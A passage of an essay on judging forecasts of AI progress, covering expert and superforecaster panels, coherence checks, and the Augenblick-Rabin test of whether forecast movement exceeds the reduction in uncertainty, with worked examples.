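The panel's forecasts of artificial general intelligence also need care because they predict how the panel will vote. The median expert gives an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a prediction about a later vote as if it were a probability, then changed the wording after criticism in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected version says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI has followed the rapid scenario.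 An expert who gives that figure might mean that there is a 23% chance that everyone will agree, or that the panel is certain to split 23 to 77. A score based on the vote wouldn't separate these two very different views.

### From near milestones to distant goals

If people who forecast near milestones well were also good at forecasting distant goals, a forecaster could test experts on this year's benchmarks and rely on the most accurate ones for forecasts about 2040.

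The Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate people didn't share any particular view of the long run. With 169 participants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be significant, so the comparison could have missed a weak link. The accuracy scores also combined questions about AI with questions about energy and weapons, which may have hidden a link for AI alone.

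Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 scored about as well on forecasts for 2025 as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Forecasters may disagree mostly about what the milestones mean for a programme's success. Suppose two forecasters both give 90% to each of the next five benchmark results. One extrapolates trends and thinks those results would give the programme a 50% chance of success. The other thinks the hardest part is still to come and puts the chance at 5%. Their scores on the benchmarks will be identical, and adding more benchmarks on which they agree wouldn't help an observer decide whom to believe.

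The record of long-range forecasting doesn't settle the question either. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' accuracy on political questions fell towards chance about five years out. A later study of slow-changing political variables found a Brier score of 0.07 (0 is perfect) for forecasts 25 years ahead. That score may not show skill, because if only 8% of the events happened, someone who always said 8% would also score about 0.07.

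More questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does say so, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by 1.09 to 1.

### Checks that need no final outcome

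A forecaster can check their forecasts for consistency years before the final result is known. Their forecast of success if the effort meets a milestone and their forecast if it misses, weighted by the probability they give each case, should average to their overall forecast.

Once the milestone has been decided, the forecaster's new probability can also be compared with the one they said they would give. Suppose they wrote that success would be 40% likely if the agents passed the month-long test, but say 60% when the agents pass. They may have learned something else in the meantime, such as how easily the agents passed. But if their forecasts regularly move further than they said they would, without any other news to explain it, they are overreacting to the milestones or had failed to imagine them properly.

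Coherence is a low bar. Someone who gives every programme a 90% chance of success, with or without its milestones, passes these checks perfectly.

### How much a forecast should move

A further test uses nothing but the history of a forecast. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who change their minds a lot ought, on average, to be learning a lot. They measure the movement of a forecast by squaring each change and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, starting from a correct prior:

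expected movement = expected reduction in p(1 − p)

The proof takes one line. If a forecast moves from p to q, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

On average, a Bayesian's next forecast equals the current one, so p − q averages zero, and so does the whole expression. The same holds for every later revision.

The first example of a milestone shows how this works. The forecast was 25%, with a 56.25% chance of rising to 40% and a 43.75% chance of falling to 5.7%. The expected movement is 0.5625 × 0.15² + 0.4375 × 0.193², or 0.029. Uncertainty starts at 0.1875 and averages 0.1586 afterwards, so it also falls by 0.029 on average. The rule doesn't hold for each outcome separately. If the programme reaches its milestone, uncertainty rises to 0.24, because 40% is closer to even odds than 25%.

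No uncertainty remains once the final outcome is known, so the expected movement over the whole life of a forecast equals its initial uncertainty, p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. For a forecast that starts at 20%, this is 0.16, and the expected total can't be more than that while the outcome is still open.

Now take someone whose forecasts for a programme over a year are 20%, 40%, 15%, 45% and 20%. The movement is:

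0.20² + 0.25² + 0.30² + 0.25² = 0.255

That is about 60% more than the expected total for the programme's entire life, yet the forecaster is as uncertain as at the start. To justify these changes in the forecast, the news would have needed likelihood ratios of about 2.7, 0.26, 4.6 and 0.31, which cancel out exactly. It seems more likely that the forecaster overreacted to each announcement.

But one path can't prove it, because the 0.16 is an average that good forecasters will often exceed. If someone correctly says 20% throughout, the programme will still succeed one time in five, which gives a movement of 0.8², or 0.64.

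The average guarantees only that a Bayesian starting at 20% has at most a 63% chance (0.16/0.255) of a movement of 0.255 or more. A stricter formula in the 2019 version of Augenblick and Rabin's paper requires a movement of about 2.2, or 35 swings of 25 points each, to reject Bayesian updating with 95% confidence from a single path starting at 20%.

The test is much stronger when it combines many paths. Augenblick and Rabin suggest, based on simulations, using it only when the total movement is at least 3. Reaching that total with forecasts that start at 20% means following about nineteen programmes to their end, and more if the same news moves several of the forecasts.

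They applied it to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second half, so this seems to be a lasting habit. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part, regardless of accuracy, so forecasters with more at stake might behave differently. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) found that people's expectations in an American survey about wages moved more than five times as much as they should have.

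A forecaster can pass the test and still be wrong. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations with 100 paths, the test detected overreaction to news 62% of the time, but it detected a starting forecast of 60% instead of the correct 50% only 6% of the time. Checking whether the changes in the forecast averaged zero detected overreaction 3% of the time and the wrong starting forecast 52% of the time. Forecasters should therefore run both checks.

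The test also requires probabilities of a specific event. The AI Futures Project mostly publishes median dates. These have moved by years in both directions, but a date can reasonably move that far if the forecaster was very unsure of it to begin with. To use the test, the project would have to state in every update the probability of, say, an Automated Coder by the end of 2028.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, using an experiment and data from betting and financial markets, that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. AI companies produce a lot of weak evidence. Suppose a company announces ten small advances in a year, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, and a forecaster treats each one as if the ratio were 1.3. A forecast of 20% should rise to 29%, but the forecaster's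 will reach 78%. Because it rises in small steps, its total movement is only about 0.03, and the movement test would not detect the error.
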